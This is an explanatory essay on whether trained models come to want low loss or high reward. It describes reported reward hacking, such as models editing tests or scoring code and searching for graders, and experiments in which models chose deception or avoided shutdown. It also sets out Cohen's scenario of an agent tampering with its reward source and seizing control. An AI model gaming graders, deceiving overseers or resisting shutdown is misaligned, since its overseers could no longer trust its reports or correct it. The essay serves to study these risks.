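# Do machine learning models want to minimise their loss?

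## What the loss does in training, and what the trained model receives

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by running a training procedure that compares the model's outputs with the outputs they want, expresses the mismatch as a single number called the loss, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss. They train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, by repeating this an enormous number of times. They then train most of these models further to increase a score called reward.

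Some writers on AI safety expect a model trained towards low loss or high reward to end up with that as its goal. Others reply that training only selects parameter values that score well, and that a good score is no evidence of wanting anything. The two camps do not always mean the same thing by "wanting". Both arguments rest on assumptions about how training works, particularly about which quantities enter the model and which do not.

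### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A model's adjustable numbers are called its weights, or parameters. The model combines an input with its weights by fixed arithmetic and returns an output. The HEP Software Foundation's *Mathematical Foundations*, a lesson for particle physicists, writes this as y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y the output and θ all the weights. The loss is a separate function that takes the model's output and the correct answer, and its value is larger the further apart they are.

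Once the data are fixed, the loss depends only on the weights. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each showing how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small number, the step size, subtracts the result from the corresponding weight, and repeats.

The smallest case is a model with one weight, y = wx, trained on a single data point, x = 2, with the correct answer y = 6. If the loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)², its slope is 4(2w − 6). When w = 1, the model outputs 2, which is 4 too low, so the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With a step size of 0.1, the update subtracts 0.1 × (−16) from w, raising it by 1.6.

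| | w | Output for x = 2 | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| After one step | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
| After two steps | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.0256 | −0.64 |

Every step removes four fifths of the remaining error, so w creeps towards 3 and the changes to it die away.

The finished model is "multiply by about 3". It does not contain the loss, the squaring or the correct answer 6. For x = 5 it returns 14.6, and no part of that calculation measures an error. Nobody could tell from the function alone which loss produced it, because gradient descent on the plain distance between 2w and 6, from the same start and with the same step size, also takes w to 3, in ten steps.

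The field's vocabulary makes it slightly unclear whose goal it is to minimise the loss. The HEP Software Foundation's lesson describes optimising a loss function as the goal of machine learning, and UCSB Library's *Learning*, another beginner's course, lists "objective function" as another name for the loss. The goal belongs to the people who run the training. A program they wrote holds the data, computes the loss and overwrites the weights.

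The toy case y = wx shows that gradient descent can drive a loss almost to zero without leaving any representation of that loss in the model. A model this simple couldn't have a goal. A network with billions of weights could contain much more, possibly including an internal process that weighs up options, and the toy case doesn't rule that out.

### The loss of a language model

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1.39 if p is 0.25, 0.69 if p is 0.5, and zero only if p is 1. Training averages this loss over vast amounts of text, and gradient descent then adjusts all the weights at once, in the same way it adjusted w above.

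The average loss cannot reach zero on text that is partly unpredictable. Suppose the phrase "the coin came up" occurs many times, followed by "heads" half the time and "tails" the other half. A model that gives each word probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on every toss. A model that gives "heads" 0.9 and "tails" 0.1 has a lower loss on heads (0.11) but a much higher one on tails (2.30), for an average of 1.20. Even odds give the lowest average loss, so no model, however capable, can average below 0.69 at that position.

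A large network can get its loss on the training text below the floor by memorising the result of each toss. This is an extreme form of overfitting, which means learning accidental details of the training data that do not carry over to new data. Developers check for overfitting by keeping some data out of training and comparing the loss on it with the loss on the training data.

A language model has access to more of the information behind its loss than y = wx does. The correct token is not an input while the model is predicting it, but it becomes one at the next position. There, a transformer (the standard design for language models) can also use some of what it computed one position earlier. The network therefore contains the information needed to compare its prediction with the outcome, although it does not contain the number −ln p. The training procedure does not settle whether a given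 model makes any such comparison, so that has to be tested empirically.

### Reward and the policy-gradient update

Next-token training needs a correct answer at every position, but many tasks have no single correct answer. A bug in a program, for example, can be fixed in many acceptable ways, and testing a fix is much easier than specifying one in advance. Reinforcement learning is the usual method for such tasks. The model produces an answer or a series of actions, and a grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, assigns a score called the reward. The training program then changes the weights to make highly scored behaviour more likely. In this setting, researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule, fixed by the weights, that turns the model's observations into probabilities over its possible actions.

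Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the main family of methods for language models, the policy-gradient methods, to one line:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

On the right, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. For a chatbot, this is the probability of a reply given the prompt. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable. Ψ is a single number that measures how well things turned out. In the simplest version, it is the reward. Multiplying the direction by Ψ gives the change to the weights, Δθ. A positive Ψ makes the action more likely, a negative Ψ makes it less likely, and a Ψ of zero leaves the weights unchanged.

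Suppose a policy has one weight, w, and chooses reply A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and reply B otherwise. At w = 0, the two replies are equally likely. Suppose the policy produces A. The slope of log π(A) is 0.5, so with a step size of 1, a reward of 1 moves w to 0.5 and raises the probability of A to 62%. A reward of 3 would have moved w to 1.5 and raised the probability to 82%, while a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 38%. The reward multiplies the change to w, but it does not appear in the formula the policy uses to choose between A and B.

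In practice, Ψ is rarely the raw reward. If all scores were positive, training would push up the probability of every reply the policy tried, including the bad ones, and learning would be slow and noisy. Training programs therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average score in the batch. In one variant that Lambert describes, the program samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each reply's reward with the average of the others. If one of four attempts to fix a bug passes the tests and receives a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, the successful attempt gets a Ψ of 1 and each failure gets −1/3. Ψ, which drives learning, is then a comparison between separate attempts, and the policy had no access to the other three while it produced any one of them.

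Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, objects on these grounds to the common comparison with training a dog. The dog gets a biscuit when it sits. The policy acts through a batch of episodes, the training program scores them afterwards, gradient descent changes the weights, and the next episode begins with no record of any score. Ringer compares training to breeding instead. If a breeder keeps only the dogs that sit, the breeder eventually gets a dog that sits, even though none of the dogs was ever given a biscuit. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, also draws a conclusion from this mechanism about what trained models value, which is a further and disputed step.

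Ringer's account correctly describes the standard algorithm. Training uses the reward to update the weights, which changes how the policy tends to act, but the policy does not receive the reward as an observation.

A coding task from *FrogNano* (2026), a work on training a small programming model, shows the separation in a realistic setting. The agent receives a software repository and a description of a problem in ordinary language. The grading program computes the reward only after the agent has stopped acting. It discards any changes the agent made to the test files, installs hidden tests, and sets the reward to 1 only if all of them pass.

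A developer can, however, make the reward an input to the model. The Decision Transformer, a design from 2021, takes the total reward the user wants as part of its input and produces actions to match.

### How a model can learn about its scoring anyway

The most direct way to give a trained model its score is through the prompt. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave language models a task, scored each answer, and then repeated the task with all the earlier answers and scores included above it, each score labelled "Reward". The weights never changed. Answers improved as these attempts accumulated, on tasks from arithmetic puzzles to creative writing, and the gains shrank when the scores were left out. The researchers concluded that the models were doing a form of reinforcement learning within the prompt.

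Later experiments make that conclusion doubtful. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) kept the earlier attempts in the prompt and changed only the scores, by reversing them, replacing them with random values or deleting them. In a model with 9 billion weights, the improvement from one attempt to the next hardly changed. They then held the earlier attempts fixed and ran six small and mid-sized models on 30 problems from each of two programming benchmarks. In 147 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, the model did better with past attempts and their true scores than with no past attempts. The true scores also beat both the random and the reversed scores in only 14 of those 147 combinations.

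Most of the benefit seems to have come from having attempts at a relevant task in the prompt, whatever their scores. Shuffled or corrupted attempts helped about as much as real ones, and only attempts that had little to do with the task helped less. Song and colleagues used a larger model, GPT-4.1, for at least some of their tasks, so the two sets of results may not conflict outright. Still, Kwon and colleagues found that a score in the prompt had a small effect, so showing that a model has access to a score isn't enough to show that the model uses it.

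Files are another channel, because agents that write software work inside a computer environment that may contain parts of the grading apparatus. In *FrogNano*, a command that lists every change recorded in the repository may reveal the official fix, which was made after the date at which the task begins. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the newest models had edited tests or scoring code in its tasks, or had obtained the reference answers used to check their work. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes shortcuts of this and other kinds available, and the share of runs involving an exploit ranged from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models.

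Designers decide how much of the grading an agent can find. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, copies the marking criteria into the agent's environment only after the agent's turn has ended. It takes the grade from the grader's output, never from a file the agent could have altered.

The last channel is the training text. Language models train on much of the public internet, including textbooks on gradient descent, papers about models that cheat their graders, and science fiction. A model can therefore describe loss and reward in general, and how developers use them, without ever having received its own score.

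Such text can also change a model's behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed a tendency of Claude to game its reward but contained no examples of it. Some documents made the models game their reward more often, and others made them do it less often. The team described the work as preliminary.

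Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a larger and more controlled test. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data. They then gave each model scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary internet text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering out most writing about AI lowered that to 31%, and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered it to 9%. The scenarios were about misconduct in general rather than scoring, so the experiment supports the broader claim that what a model reads about AI systems affects how it acts when given the role of one.

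A model can also act on a guess about how it will be graded, even if the guess is wrong. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's model o3 through a stretch of reinforcement learning. In its written reasoning, o3 increasingly discussed how a task might be graded, and it searched its environment more often for a grader that it assumed was there.

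### Frozen weights and distribution shift

When training ends, developers normally freeze the weights. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates the usual order with an imaginary coding assistant. Its developers train, freeze, evaluate and release it, and users then work with the same frozen model for months. In ordinary use no program computes a loss, and often there is nothing to compute it from, because a new conversation has no "correct" next token. The model's behaviour can still vary with its prompt, which may include notes or files from earlier sessions, but a bad answer does not change the weights. Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating while it serves users, would remove this boundary between training and use.

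Frozen weights matter most when a model's inputs differ from its training data, which researchers call distribution shift. Suppose, for example, that the one-weight model's single data point came from the rule y = x + 4. At x = 2 the rule gives 6, and the model learned to multiply by about 3, so its training loss was near zero. At x = 10 the model returns about 30, but the right answer is 14, so the squared error is around 250.

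A well-known case from reinforcement learning has the same structure. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in CoinRun, a simple video game, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) says the agent learned to run rightward rather than to seek the coin. Both habits earn full reward as long as the coin is at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran to the right-hand end anyway. Its weights were frozen, so missing the coin did not change how it played the next level.

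## What "wanting to minimise loss" could mean

The sentence "the model wants to minimise its loss" is ambiguous because "wants" and "loss" can each mean more than one thing. Two people can agree on how training works and on the results of every experiment, but still disagree about whether the sentence is true because they read it differently.

### Four uses of the word "loss"

In 2022 Alex Turner, who argued that trained models don't aim at reward, distinguished four things AI researchers mean by "loss".

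People sometimes use "loss" to mean a computation. An engineer who says that the loss updated the network is talking about arithmetic that a computer carried out during training. At other times, people mean the mathematical function that this arithmetic implements, as when they prove a theorem about it. The two can differ. If a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus sign, the function in the programmer's notes is still correct, but gradient descent uses the number that the faulty code produces. Neither use of the word implies anything about what a trained model wants.

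Researchers also treat a loss as a stand-in for something the developers want, such as good novels. Turner would drop this use because it blurs several claims. Calling a loss "aligned with" writing good novels might mean that a model can get a low loss only by writing a good novel. Or it might mean that training on this loss, with a particular network and dataset, produces a model that writes good novels when asked. If a panel of flawless critics assigned the loss, the first claim would be true, but gradient descent might still stall at a model that writes mediocre novels, or produce one that writes well only on the kinds of prompt the panel used. Turner would rather ask how the developers want the model to think, and why this training should produce that thinking.

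That seems right about goals, though the shorthand can be useful. Gradient descent tends to remove behaviour that gets a high loss, at least on the training data, so it helps to know whether bad behaviour would get one.

The remaining use, which is the one in the sentence at issue, describes an agent that cares about its loss. Turner accepts this as shorthand if the speaker specifies which loss the agent cares about, and in what form.

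### What the model would have to want

One possible meaning is wanting a number in a computer's memory to be low. A model could in principle want this of the loss value that the training program writes to memory, though no such value exists in ordinary use after training. Leo Gao, whom Turner quotes, pointed out that the corresponding idea for reward covers many different goals. A policy might want a certain memory register to hold a large number, the reward function to return larger values, or one transistor to misfire. It could care about one of these and be indifferent to the others.

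Wanting to minimise loss could also mean wanting to predict accurately whatever text comes next, but this is ambiguous too. In the earlier coin toss example, the best possible forecast has an average loss of 0.69, while a good model's loss on a page that repeats one word is close to zero. A model that wants a low total loss therefore has a reason to prefer the repetitive page, but one that wants each prediction to be as good as the text allows does not, because it can achieve that in both cases. Gradient descent on a fixed dataset does not distinguish between these desires, because the model cannot choose easier text and the same predictions satisfy both.

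A model might instead want low average loss on the original training dataset. That would be an odd desire for a model in use, since a conversation with a user can't change that dataset. At most, such a model could answer each prompt as though it came from the dataset.

In reinforcement learning, wanting to minimise loss would most naturally mean wanting the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues use "grader" broadly, to cover a reward model in training, an automatic marker in a test and a monitor that watches a model in use, so there can still be a grader to please after the weights are frozen. This desire also comes in several versions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on what a misaligned model might pursue, describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode. It argues that similar motives, such as wanting to be deployed whatever the reward,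 are about as plausible and carry different risks.

### Loss on text outside the training data

All this assumes that "the loss" has a definite value wherever the model might go looking for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, ran into trouble with that assumption in *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?* (2021). "Base objective" is a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, for the criterion that training uses to select among possible models. Kokotajlo wanted to describe a case in which GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, does much worse by that criterion in use than it did in training. To do so, he needed to know how the criterion applies to a prompt that is not in the training data. He listed four versions:

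- Predict the next word.
- Predict the next word, supposing that the text is typical internet text from 2019.
- Predict the next word, supposing that the text is a random draw from the training dataset, with the weighting OpenAI used.
- The same, but counting only the text that GPT-3 actually processed in training.

Suppose the prompt is the opening of a news story dated March 2031. Under the first version, the right continuation is whatever a newspaper prints in 2031. Under the second, it is what someone writing online in 2019 would have put under that date, which is probably fiction. The last two depend on how often each word follows this opening in the dataset, so if the opening never occurs there, the calculation is zero divided by zero and gives no answer. They are also the closest to what OpenAI did when it trained the model.

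The one-weight model from earlier has the same problem. Its error at x = 10 was large because the true rule was y = x + 4, but it would have been close to zero if the true rule were y = 3x. Both rules fit the single data point exactly, so the training loss can't be used to tell which one is true.

One respondent saw no problem here. They argued that for text GPT-3 never trained on, the only fact about the training signal is what it would have been if OpenAI had included that text. The same respondent thought the fourth version was confused, since "the training data" already means the data the model saw.

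Hubinger replied that Kokotajlo was asking the wrong question. He suggested asking for a "training story", an account of what kind of model the developers hope to get and why they expect this training to produce it. Developers of language models usually hope the models will generalise in some better way than by optimising predictive accuracy, so it is true but unhelpful to point out that a model might not have predictive accuracy as its goal. Kokotajlo worried that training stories would make it easy for developers to assure themselves that a model does what they meant. A fixed objective at least prompts critics to list how it differs from human values.

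Kokotajlo also used this ambiguity to argue against people who say that you get what you train for, and that GPT-3's goal, if it has one, is therefore to maximise predictive accuracy. Kokotajlo would ask whether they mean accuracy on everything, accuracy on the dataset, or a high reading in some reward channel. Whichever they pick, training could plausibly produce one of the others, because all of them fit the training record. This is a good argument against confidence about which goal a model has. It doesn't show that GPT-3 has any of these goals, and Kokotajlo didn't offer it as proof of that.

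### The rule, or the rule with its data

A related ambiguity appears in a 2024 dispute. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that even hard training on an exact loss function does not create an "explicit internal representation of the loss function" that the AI keeps pursuing in new environments. Yudkowsky meant this as a warning to anyone who hopes to instil a goal by choosing the right loss. The programmer Zack Davis objected in *Deep learning is function approximation* (2024), agreeing that training creates no such representation but asking why anyone would want one, or what it would even be. Like the one-weight model, a straight line fitted by minimising squared error does not contain the fitting procedure. Davis also asked "Mean squared error of what?", since squared error means nothing until you know which data it applies to.

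A small calculation supports Davis's point. Suppose a model can only output one constant, and the data are the numbers 1, 2 and 9. Minimising squared error gives the mean, 4, while minimising absolute error gives the median, 2. But minimising squared error also gives 2 if the data are 1, 2 and 3. So a model that always outputs 2 could have come from either rule, and each rule can produce different models from different data.

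A commenter replied that Davis and Yudkowsky meant different things by "loss function". For Davis, it is the general rule, L(data, model), which takes both a dataset and a model. For Yudkowsky, it is that rule with the dataset filled in, so that only the model can vary. Textbooks distinguish the two. *Theory of Deep Learning* defines a loss for a single example, a training loss that averages it over the dataset, and an expected loss that averages it over the whole distribution the examples came from. Kokotajlo had difficulty saying which distribution that should be.

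Davis's question has a sensible answer once the data is specified. If the dataset records which outcomes people rated as good or bad, a developer might well want a network to represent that pattern and hope that it carries over to unrated outcomes. Nobody would want the network to represent squaring for its own sake. On this point, the dispute does seem to be mostly about wording.

Another commenter thought a real disagreement remained. If a model reaches the lowest possible loss on its data, then on that data it makes exactly the same choices as an agent whose only aim is low loss. Decision theorists often ascribe preferences this way, from choices alone. In that sense even a fitted line "minimises squared error", and Davis was wrong to call the idea meaningless. But perfect choices on the training data are not enough for what Yudkowsky called an "explicit internal representation".

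The same commenter added that a network that did try to minimise its loss on the original data would probably do nothing catastrophic, because it would plan only for the world in that data. It might also do nothing its developers wanted, since they want suitable responses to new inputs and the loss on the original data does not specify what those are.

Davis did not rule out that a large network could contain an agent, but he thought it more likely that someone would deliberately build an agent with a trained network as one of its parts.

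### Kinds of wanting

The fitted line wants a low loss only in the behavioural sense that its outputs match those of something trying to achieve one. This is the weakest sense of the word, and it rarely identifies a single want. For example, a model that always predicts 2 could match an agent that minimises absolute error on one dataset and an agent that minimises squared error on another. Formal definitions of a goal add conditions, usually about how the system would act if circumstances changed.

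A representational sense also requires that the network contain a representation of the loss, the reward or the grader, and that this representation affect what the model does. Højmark and colleagues build their definition of reward-seeking on this. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader, or some other part of the scoring process, and its beliefs about what that process rewards guide its behaviour. A model that reliably earns high reward but has no concept of a grader does not count. The degree of reward-seeking can also differ between settings. The same model might rely on rough habits about pleasing users in ordinary chat, and reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training.

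A model that does represent the grader may care about approval for different reasons. A terminal reward-seeker treats approval as an end in itself. An instrumental reward-seeker seeks approval as a means to another goal. For example, it may expect its developers to retrain it if it scores badly, which might remove that goal. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, made the same distinction between terminal and instrumental "training-gamers".

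The two kinds of reward-seeker behave alike while a grader is watching and its verdict matters, and Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both. Their behaviour diverges when oversight weakens. An instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to keep satisfying a grader that can no longer affect anything it cares about, so it can turn to its other goal. A terminal reward-seeker is harder to predict when no grader is present, because the approval it was tracking is undefined. This is another case of Kokotajlo's problem, that a score people defined for one set of situations has no value in another until someone, or something in the model, extends the definition.

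### Turner's test for a reward optimiser

Turner later proposed a test that doesn't require looking inside the model. Under this test, an agent is a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If training rewarded such an agent for eating pizza, it would choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward.

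The test can disagree with a representational definition. A simple policy that presses a reward button out of habit could pass the test without having any concept of reward. A model that uses its beliefs about the grader only to choose between options it otherwise rates about equally would fail, although Højmark and colleagues would count it as reward-seeking to some degree.

The test also depends on how "the task" is defined. If a coding agent writes the expected answers into its program so that the tests pass, Turner classes this as specification gaming rather than choosing reward over the task, since the agent may have taken "make the tests pass" to be the task. Turner therefore set a stricter standard for a public prediction on this question. The model must choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time, in varied settings. It must have learned to do so from ordinary reinforcement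 learning, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so. It must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the score.

Even that last condition is imprecise. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a program run faster, and the agent overwrites the timer so that it always reads zero. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* separates specification gaming, where an agent arranges the world so that its reward function gives a high value in an unintended way, from tampering with the function's inputs, where the agent feeds it false evidence of success. The agent has faked the evidence if the timer is an input, like a camera pointed at a robot, but has rewritten the function if the timer is part of it. The agent did the same thing in both cases, so the label depends on where the developer draws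 the boundary of the reward function.

### What each reading predicts

Turner's method of separating two things that normally go together also works for loss. The table below applies it to three imaginary cases. In the first, the model can edit the log where a training program records its loss. In the second, it can choose between predicting ordinary prose and predicting a page that repeats one word. In the third, it receives a prompt unlike anything in its training data. In every row except the top one, the model understands its situation and cares about only one thing. That is the thing the row names, except in the bottom row, where it is the further goal that approval serves.

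A real model might edit a log because it was prompted to, or because it was trained on stories about AI systems that do so. A choice that conflicts with a row is therefore stronger evidence against that row's reading than a matching choice is for it.

| Reading | Offered an edit of its loss log | Offered easier text to predict | Given an unfamiliar prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss is a computation or formula used in training, and the model wants nothing | No prediction; depends on what training made likely | No prediction | Output depends on how the learned function extends to new inputs |
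| The loss stands in for the developers' goal (say, good novels), and the model has that goal | No reason to accept; no novel improves | Indifferent, unless it helps with a novel | Does whatever best serves the goal |
| A low number in a memory register | Accepts if the log is that number; a copy stored elsewhere is no use | Accepts if the loss on that text goes into the register | Predicts well only if that lowers the number |
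| Low total loss on whatever text comes | No reason to accept; its predictions stay the same | Accepts | Predicts, and steers towards predictable text where it can |
| The best prediction that each text allows | No reason to accept | Indifferent | Predicts as well as it can |
| Low average loss on the original dataset | No reason to accept | Indifferent; the dataset is fixed | Nothing at stake; may respond as if the prompt came from the dataset |
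| The grader's approval, as an end in itself | Accepts if the edit would win approval | Accepts if the grader ignores difficulty | Guesses what a grader would reward; with no grader, behaviour is undetermined |
| The grader's approval, as a means to another goal | Accepts if the edit helps that goal and the risk of discovery is low | Accepts if a better score helps that goal | Seeks approval if it believes a grader has power over it; otherwise pursues the other goal |

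## The view that trained models come to pursue loss or reward

The main arguments for this view are about reward rather than prediction loss. A model that predicts a fixed dataset can lower its loss only by predicting better. An agent in reinforcement learning acts in an environment that may contain its grader, so it may have ways to score well other than doing its task better.

In the imaginary debate *Self dialogue do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs*, a pessimist illustrates the basic intuition with a machine that hands out a cookie whenever some random thing happens, such as a cloud passing overhead. People who use the machine come to want cookies rather than clouds, and if they could take the cookies straight from the machine, they would never think about clouds again. The pessimist expects a powerful AI to be motivated by its reward in the same way.

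But people taste the cookies, whereas a model never receives its reward under standard training. A defender of the pessimist's conclusion has to explain how a model could come to want something it never receives.

### Testing where the reward comes from

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne stated the case as a set of explicit assumptions in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Cohen explained it in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, starting with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. This assumes away the problem of specifying what people want. Engineers point a camera at the box, a program reads the number off the image, and an AI agent receives that number as its reward.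 Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions change the number.

After a while, two hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed. Reward could equal the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or the number the camera records, which is the proximal model. The two numbers have always matched because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera. The agent could test which hypothesis is right by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens, and its reward would then match the number on the paper.

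Cohen argues that a very advanced agent would run a test like this and act on the result, given six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments cost it little.
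5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some plan would let it take over the world.
6. It can beat less capable players at any game that it is possible to win.

Given assumptions 1 to 4, the agent runs the test and drops the distal model. It then does best by permanently controlling what the camera sees. If it merely taped a "1" over the lens, or overwrote the memory cell that holds its reward, people would switch it off. Cohen therefore expects it to do nothing conspicuous until it can stop them, a step that relies on the last two assumptions. Even when its control is nearly certain, the agent still benefits from a plan that cuts the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, and that plan could use energy that people need to grow food.

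A rough calculation shows how much the argument depends on assumption 3. Let p be the probability the agent initially assigns to the proximal model, g the extra reward per step it could get by exploiting the camera, c the reward it gives up to run the test, and T the number of future steps it cares about. The test is worth running if p × g × T is greater than c. If p is 0.1, g is 0.4 and c is 1, the agent should run the test when it cares about more than 25 steps. If p is one in a billion and g and c are unchanged, it should run the test only when it cares about more than 2.5 billion steps.

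Cohen accepts that assumption 3 fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a theory that includes a planet and a computer on it running a chess game that someone could interfere with. But an agent whose work involves cameras, computers and the people who maintain them has to model all of these anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

According to Cohen, this is also the assumption that critics such as Turner deny. They say a trained agent may simply want to win at chess. In Cohen's terms, such an agent is convinced that reward comes only from winning, and it needs an enormous built-in bias to be so sure of this hypothesis when another fits the data equally well.

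Ringer's point, that the policy never receives the reward, seems to block the argument even earlier, at assumption 1. Cohen answers by using "reward" more loosely. For example, an agent that plays each of a series of video games 50 times before moving on to the next has to find out during play what counts as success. It must therefore treat something it observes, such as a score on the screen, as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with the physical source of that observation. For a chat assistant, the evidence might be users saying "perfect, that's great".

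The best reply is that an agent can treat a signal as evidence about its task without wanting the signal. A doctor reads a thermometer to find out whether a patient's fever has gone, and gains nothing by cooling the thermometer. Cohen's conclusion follows only for an agent that wants the signal itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes such an agent, which is supposed to learn whether its job is to gather rocks or diamonds but finds that it gets more reward by rewriting its own reward function and avoiding correction. According to the paper, there is no reason in principle why advanced systems couldn't find such exploits, but it is discussing systems designed to maximise reward. The dispute is over whether ordinary training produces such systems.

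Cohen's simplest argument that a trained system comes to pursue reward is that it is unlikely to get far more reward than any person could without trying to. Humans look like a counterexample, since evolution selected them for leaving descendants and few of them try to leave as many as possible. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and acts only on situations that have really occurred. Sperm banks, which let men have many more children, are too recent for evolution to have adapted anyone to them. A training program with a good model of the world could generate imaginary situations containing sperm banks and correct a policy that handled them badly.

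The argument applies to real models only if they learn their goals while they run, care about long stretches of time, and can easily represent their own scoring. Cohen notes that an agent concerned only with its next few rewards would not find the experiments worthwhile. Kwon and colleagues found that scores in the prompt made little difference to small and mid-sized language models. This is some evidence against assumption 1 for those models, though none of them was the very advanced planner Cohen has in mind.

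### One aim for every task

Redwood Research starts instead from the breadth of training. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train one model on many kinds of task, with many kinds of grader.
2. The aim "do what scores well" leads to high-scoring behaviour on all of them, provided the model can work out what each grader rewards.
3. A narrower habit, such as checking a program for off-by-one errors, helps only on the tasks it suits.
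4. Training strengthens whatever contributed to a high score, so it strengthens an aim that helps everywhere more often than a habit that helps in one place.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at each of 1,000 kinds of task. Training has 10 chances to strengthen a habit that suits only one kind, but 10,000 to strengthen the general aim of getting low loss or high reward. The general aim also guides the model on a new kind of task, for which it has no habits yet. If training favours simpler models, that also favours one aim over a thousand habits. Researchers have begun to work out mathematically when such aims spread.

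The count of 10,000 makes the general aim look more useful than it is, though. Aiming to "do what scores well" isn't enough to fix a bug. The model still has to learn to program, and once it has, it may write code that passes the tests without considering a grader. "Do what the user is asking for" also applies to every task. If all 1,000 graders were accurate, a model with that aim would score as well as one that wanted the score, so the reward would not favour either.

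So the argument works only if graders make mistakes and the model can tell when they do. Even then, developers can reduce the advantage of wanting the score. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that it may exploit the grader, so a model that follows instructions can score about as well as one that wants the score. Redwood Research mentions this technique as one reason the motives it describes may never arise.

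### Is reward a natural thing to want?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to Cohen's paper and to a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Ngo thought both put too much weight on models that learn to want reward.

In Ngo's view, reward is a hard goal to learn because it is abstract and far removed from what a policy observes, which can include text and video but usually doesn't include reward. Similarly, people care much more about their children, whom they can see, than about spreading their genes. The idea of reward also becomes strange outside training. If developers used a reward-seeking model without scoring it, its top priority would be to persuade them to add the conversation to the training data, and they would probably notice.

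Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, disagreed with almost all of this. He argued that humans had no concept of genes while evolution was shaping them, but AI systems will understand reward during training. In his view, reward also has a reasonable meaning after deployment, as the score an episode would get if the developers sampled it for training, and developers do train on samples of real use. He also argued that a reward-seeking model would not try to get its episodes into the training data, because gradient descent acts only on episodes that are already there. If a model sacrificed reward on those episodes to make their selection more likely, training would weaken that tendency.

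Ngo raised a harder case, in which an agent has good reason to believe that its developers will train on an episode only if it misbehaves badly. Ngo thought that an agent that maximises reward on the assumption that it is in training would misbehave just enough to make that assumption true. Christiano replied that the misbehaviour would get a low reward, so training would teach the agent to ignore its influence over which episodes the developers train on.

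Christiano's most important argument gives a reason to expect the grading mistakes that the argument from generality relies on. After a model does a task, people have to believe that it did and give it a high reward before gradient descent makes the behaviour more likely. Because people misjudge work, many training examples will call for different behaviour depending on whether the aim is to do the task or to convince people that it was done. On those examples, a model that cares about people's verdict outscores one that cares only about the task. If training still produces the model that cares only about the task, it has failed to find an available improvement.

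Still, Christiano put the chances at about 50-50, and Cotra gave a similar figure for models caring about some version of reward. Christiano also conceded that deliberately pursuing reward might score little better than a mixture of rules of thumb, in which case it is hard to predict which of the two gradient descent will find. Ngo found it plausible that a model might want reward on the current episode, or seek reward as a means to something else, but doubted that it would come to want reward over the long term for its own sake.

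Another participant in the exchange made an argument about timing that is harder to answer. When a model chooses an action, it can already see the coin or the finish line, but the reward for that action does not exist yet. Training can therefore make the model want the coin first. If the model only later learns to predict its reward accurately, it will already want the coin and have no reason to start wanting the reward instead.

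The order may be different for language models. The text they are trained on before reinforcement learning describes graders, so the concept of reward is available from the start. But that text also describes helpful assistants and careful programmers, so the goal of being helpful is available just as early.

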